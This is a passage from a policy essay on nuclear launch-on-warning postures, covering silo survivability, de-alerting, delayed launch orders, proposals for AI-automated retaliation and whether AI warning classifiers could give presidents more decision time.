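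The number of survivors depends heavily on the chance that one warhead destroys the silo it targets. The table gives the expected number of survivors out of 400 for three invented values of that chance, assuming each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| Attack | Warheads used | Survivors if each warhead has a 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per silo | 400 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
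| Two per silo | 800 | 256 | 100 | 16 |
| Three per silo | 1,200 | 205 | 50 | 3 |
| Largest attack | 1,386 | 186 | 38 | 2 |

In the largest attack, close to 200 missiles would survive only if most warheads failed to destroy their silos. If the warheads are accurate, a president who waits should expect to lose nearly all the silo-based missiles. But Russia would have used 1,386 warheads to destroy about 400 American ones, since each silo-based missile carries only one, and the submarines at sea could still retaliate.

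China would lose more by waiting. *Is the Hunt Back On*, an article published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, models an American first strike that leaves no more than two or three Chinese silo-based missiles, even if China has loaded all its new silos. The article counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit. A Chinese leader who trusted this model and doubted that mobile missiles and submarines would survive could not treat waiting after an abstention as low-risk.

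### Relieving the pressure while keeping prompt launch

Chambers and colleagues, in their study for Congress, looked for ways to ease time pressure without giving up the option of prompt launch. One was to watch for signs of an attack before any missile is launched, such as movements of enemy forces or intercepted orders. American watch cells tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day during the Cold War, but they found that this vigilance had since weakened. If such signs led aides to assemble the president and advisers in advance, the five minutes that Blair allowed for notification would be free for other uses.

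Knowing what is routine would also help officers interpret a flag. If Russia's mobile missiles are in their garrisons as usual, an abstention is more likely to come from sunlight on a cloud than from an attack. The study warned that analysts might read too much into an adversary's actions, but considered this manageable because early signs would prompt planning, not a launch. A misread sign would still make officers think the next unexplained flag was more likely to be an attack.

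The study's most cost-effective recommendations concerned preparation. It proposed a handbook for nuclear crises, better links between the president and advisers, and regular exercises for the senior officials who would join the call. Its team expected the exercises to be hard to arrange because officials have little free time and may fear embarrassment if accounts of a poor performance leak. An exercise would be a good place for a president's advisers to encounter an "undetermined" report for the first time.

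If more nuclear forces could survive an attack, a president would lose less by waiting. The Obama administration considered a mobile land-based missile, partly to allow more time for a decision, but decided to replace the existing silo-based missiles instead. The study also suggested planning for faster dispersal of bombers and submarines in a crisis. Its non-nuclear option, fast conventional missiles, might replace a nuclear strike on enemy launchers in a regional war. These missiles would do little for a president facing an unresolved warning of a massive attack, because conventional strikes cannot save the silos once the warheads are on their way.

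None of these measures changes the latest time at which silo-based missiles can be launched. They help the president be better informed by then, or reduce the harm of not having launched.

### The case for keeping the prompt option

Chambers and colleagues rejected a fourth approach, giving up prompt launch altogether. A president could do this through a private change of policy, a public declaration, or de-alerting, which means physically changing the weapons so that crews need hours or days to launch them. Their main objection is that an attacker who expects American missiles to stay in their silos can plan with more confidence. The attacker could also strike in several waves, checking after each one which silos remained.

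If weapons were taken off alert, both sides would want to make them ready again in a crisis, and an enemy might attack before the United States had finished. Crews who no longer trained for daily readiness might also make more mistakes when alert resumed. A bipartisan commission in 2009 and the Pentagon's 2010 nuclear review had already rejected de-alerting, and the commission recommended giving presidents more time and information instead. The study thought a joint arrangement with Russia might be worth pursuing but doubted that Moscow would agree. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues that de-alerting is the only way to demonstrate that a president has given up the option to launch on attack, but that de-alerting would be dangerous while China expands its arsenal.

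These objections apply only partly to the delayed order, which Winnefeld proposed three months after the study appeared. Crews would stay on alert and the president could still launch at once, so there would be no race to restore readiness. The deterrence objection depends on whether an attacker would doubt that the United States would retaliate after waiting. *Launch Under Attack* argues that the prompt option adds nothing to deterrence, because the United States would respond to a genuine attack anyway.

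Critics and defenders also disagree about how much pressure the president would feel. Chambers and colleagues thought it would usually be slight, because enough American forces would survive for a president to be able to wait. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, thought that a posture able to send a thousand weapons against thousands of targets has a momentum that pushes presidents toward plans written in advance. Both views could be correct, since surviving forces do not by themselves make waiting easy. Chambers and colleagues' account of deterrence also relies partly on haste, because Russia might hesitate to attack if an American president would have only minutes to decide and could respond unpredictably. An abstaining classifier that made presidents more deliberate would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch but weaken this source of deterrence.

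### Letting machines respond

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin drew a different conclusion from short warning times in their 2019 essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, suggesting that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave so little time that a first strike might disable the command system before anyone could retaliate. Very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use.

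Most objections concern errors. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the automated flight-control system that caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and to the lack of real data on nuclear war for training automated systems. They also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased output contributed to a 1983 scare in which Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

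An automated response would also remove the main use of abstention, which is to pass uncertain cases to a person. If the system launches without human approval, the designer must decide in advance whether to treat an unresolved flag as an attack, treat it as no attack, or wait longer. Waiting only postpones the decision until the deadline. An officer could judge the flag instead, but would face the same shortage of time that led to the automation.

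Governments might still favor automation because it could make their threats more believable. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey on the imagined invasion of Estonia, 800 members of the British public thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out its nuclear threat if a computer would decide than if President Putin would. They also thought accidental use was about 13 points more likely. In another study, 117 members of parliament gave almost the same estimates in both cases (39.1% and 38.5%), but were about nine points less likely to support defying the threat when the system was automated. Neither survey tested a threat to retaliate for a first strike.

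### Whether AI can buy time

Schwartz and Horowitz also report the more modest claim that AI could give leaders more time to think by making early warning faster and more accurate. On Blair's schedule, software that instantly did all the warning teams' work before the H+4 report would give the president at most three more minutes. Another five minutes pass between the president's decision and the end of the crews' preparations at H+22. Automation could shorten this period too, but it includes the checks that an order is genuine.

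Abstention reduces the time saved in the cases where leaders need it most. If software saves two minutes on the events it labels and none on those it declines to label, all the saved time goes to the easy ones. The president would still benefit when a clear warning was real, because choosing a response also takes time. A doubtful warning would reach the president no earlier than before, and perhaps later if the crew had waited for the software.

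A better argument for AI is that it could prevent some false warnings from reaching the president. Chambers and colleagues similarly suggested that, because faster detection gains so little, the United States could put sensor reliability first, with more resistance to cyberattack and several independent sources of warning.

Planners could also use the saved minutes to adopt a faster launch posture. In the rough estimate for a submarine attack with a 15-minute flight time, a president willing to launch only the first silo-based missiles had to decide by H+10, just as the first briefing ended. If software delivered the first report at H+1 instead of H+4, the briefing could end at H+7, leaving three minutes to decide. That would make launch on warning barely possible against an attack that the country could otherwise only ride out. If planners then adopted the shorter schedule for every kind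 of warning, the software would add no decision time in a land-based attack.

There is no public evidence that planners intend this, but better warning has led to a faster posture before, when the infrared satellites of the 1970s made launch on warning practical. A government that wanted AI to allow longer deliberation would have to commit to using the time that way, for example by setting a minimum interval between a confirmed warning and a launch order.

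### American policy

According to Chambers and colleagues, the United States has for decades kept the option of launching under attack while planning not to depend on it. Falcone and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that President Biden still had the option and that any future president would too. Official guidance quoted by War on the Rocks lists maximising decision time as one reason for keeping it. If crews can launch quickly, the president can decide later.

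The position in late 2026 is less certain. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service described the option as available, but its account, like Falcone and colleagues', predates President Trump's second term. A president can change internal procedures without announcing it, so any change since then might not be public. In September 2026 the Pentagon requested software that delivers results within seconds, so it still values speed, but the request covers space and missile threats in general. Anyone designing a warning classifier is safest assuming that the president can still launch under attack.

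### An unresolved flag under each posture

The table assumes a large attack from Russian territory and Blair's times. In the "delayed order" row, the president has already given the order.

| Posture | Time available to resolve the flag | What happens if nobody resolves it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt launch available | Until H+17 | The missiles stay in their silos unless the president launches despite the doubt | A launch on a false warning |
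| Prompt launch available, with more survivable forces | Until H+17 | The same, but fewer missiles are lost if the attack is real | The same, with less pressure to launch |
| Delayed order | Until the order takes effect, a few hours later | The strike goes ahead unless somebody cancels it | A failed cancellation after a false warning |
| Ride-out only | Until about H+30, when warheads land or fail to arrive | No launch until a surviving leader orders one | The loss of everyone who could give the order |
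| De-alerted forces | Until about H+30 for the warning itself | No launch for hours or days, though commanders may start restoring readiness | A race to restore readiness in a crisis |
| Automated launch without human approval | Until the limit that the designer set | Whatever the designer chose in advance | A mistaken launch that nobody had a chance to stop |
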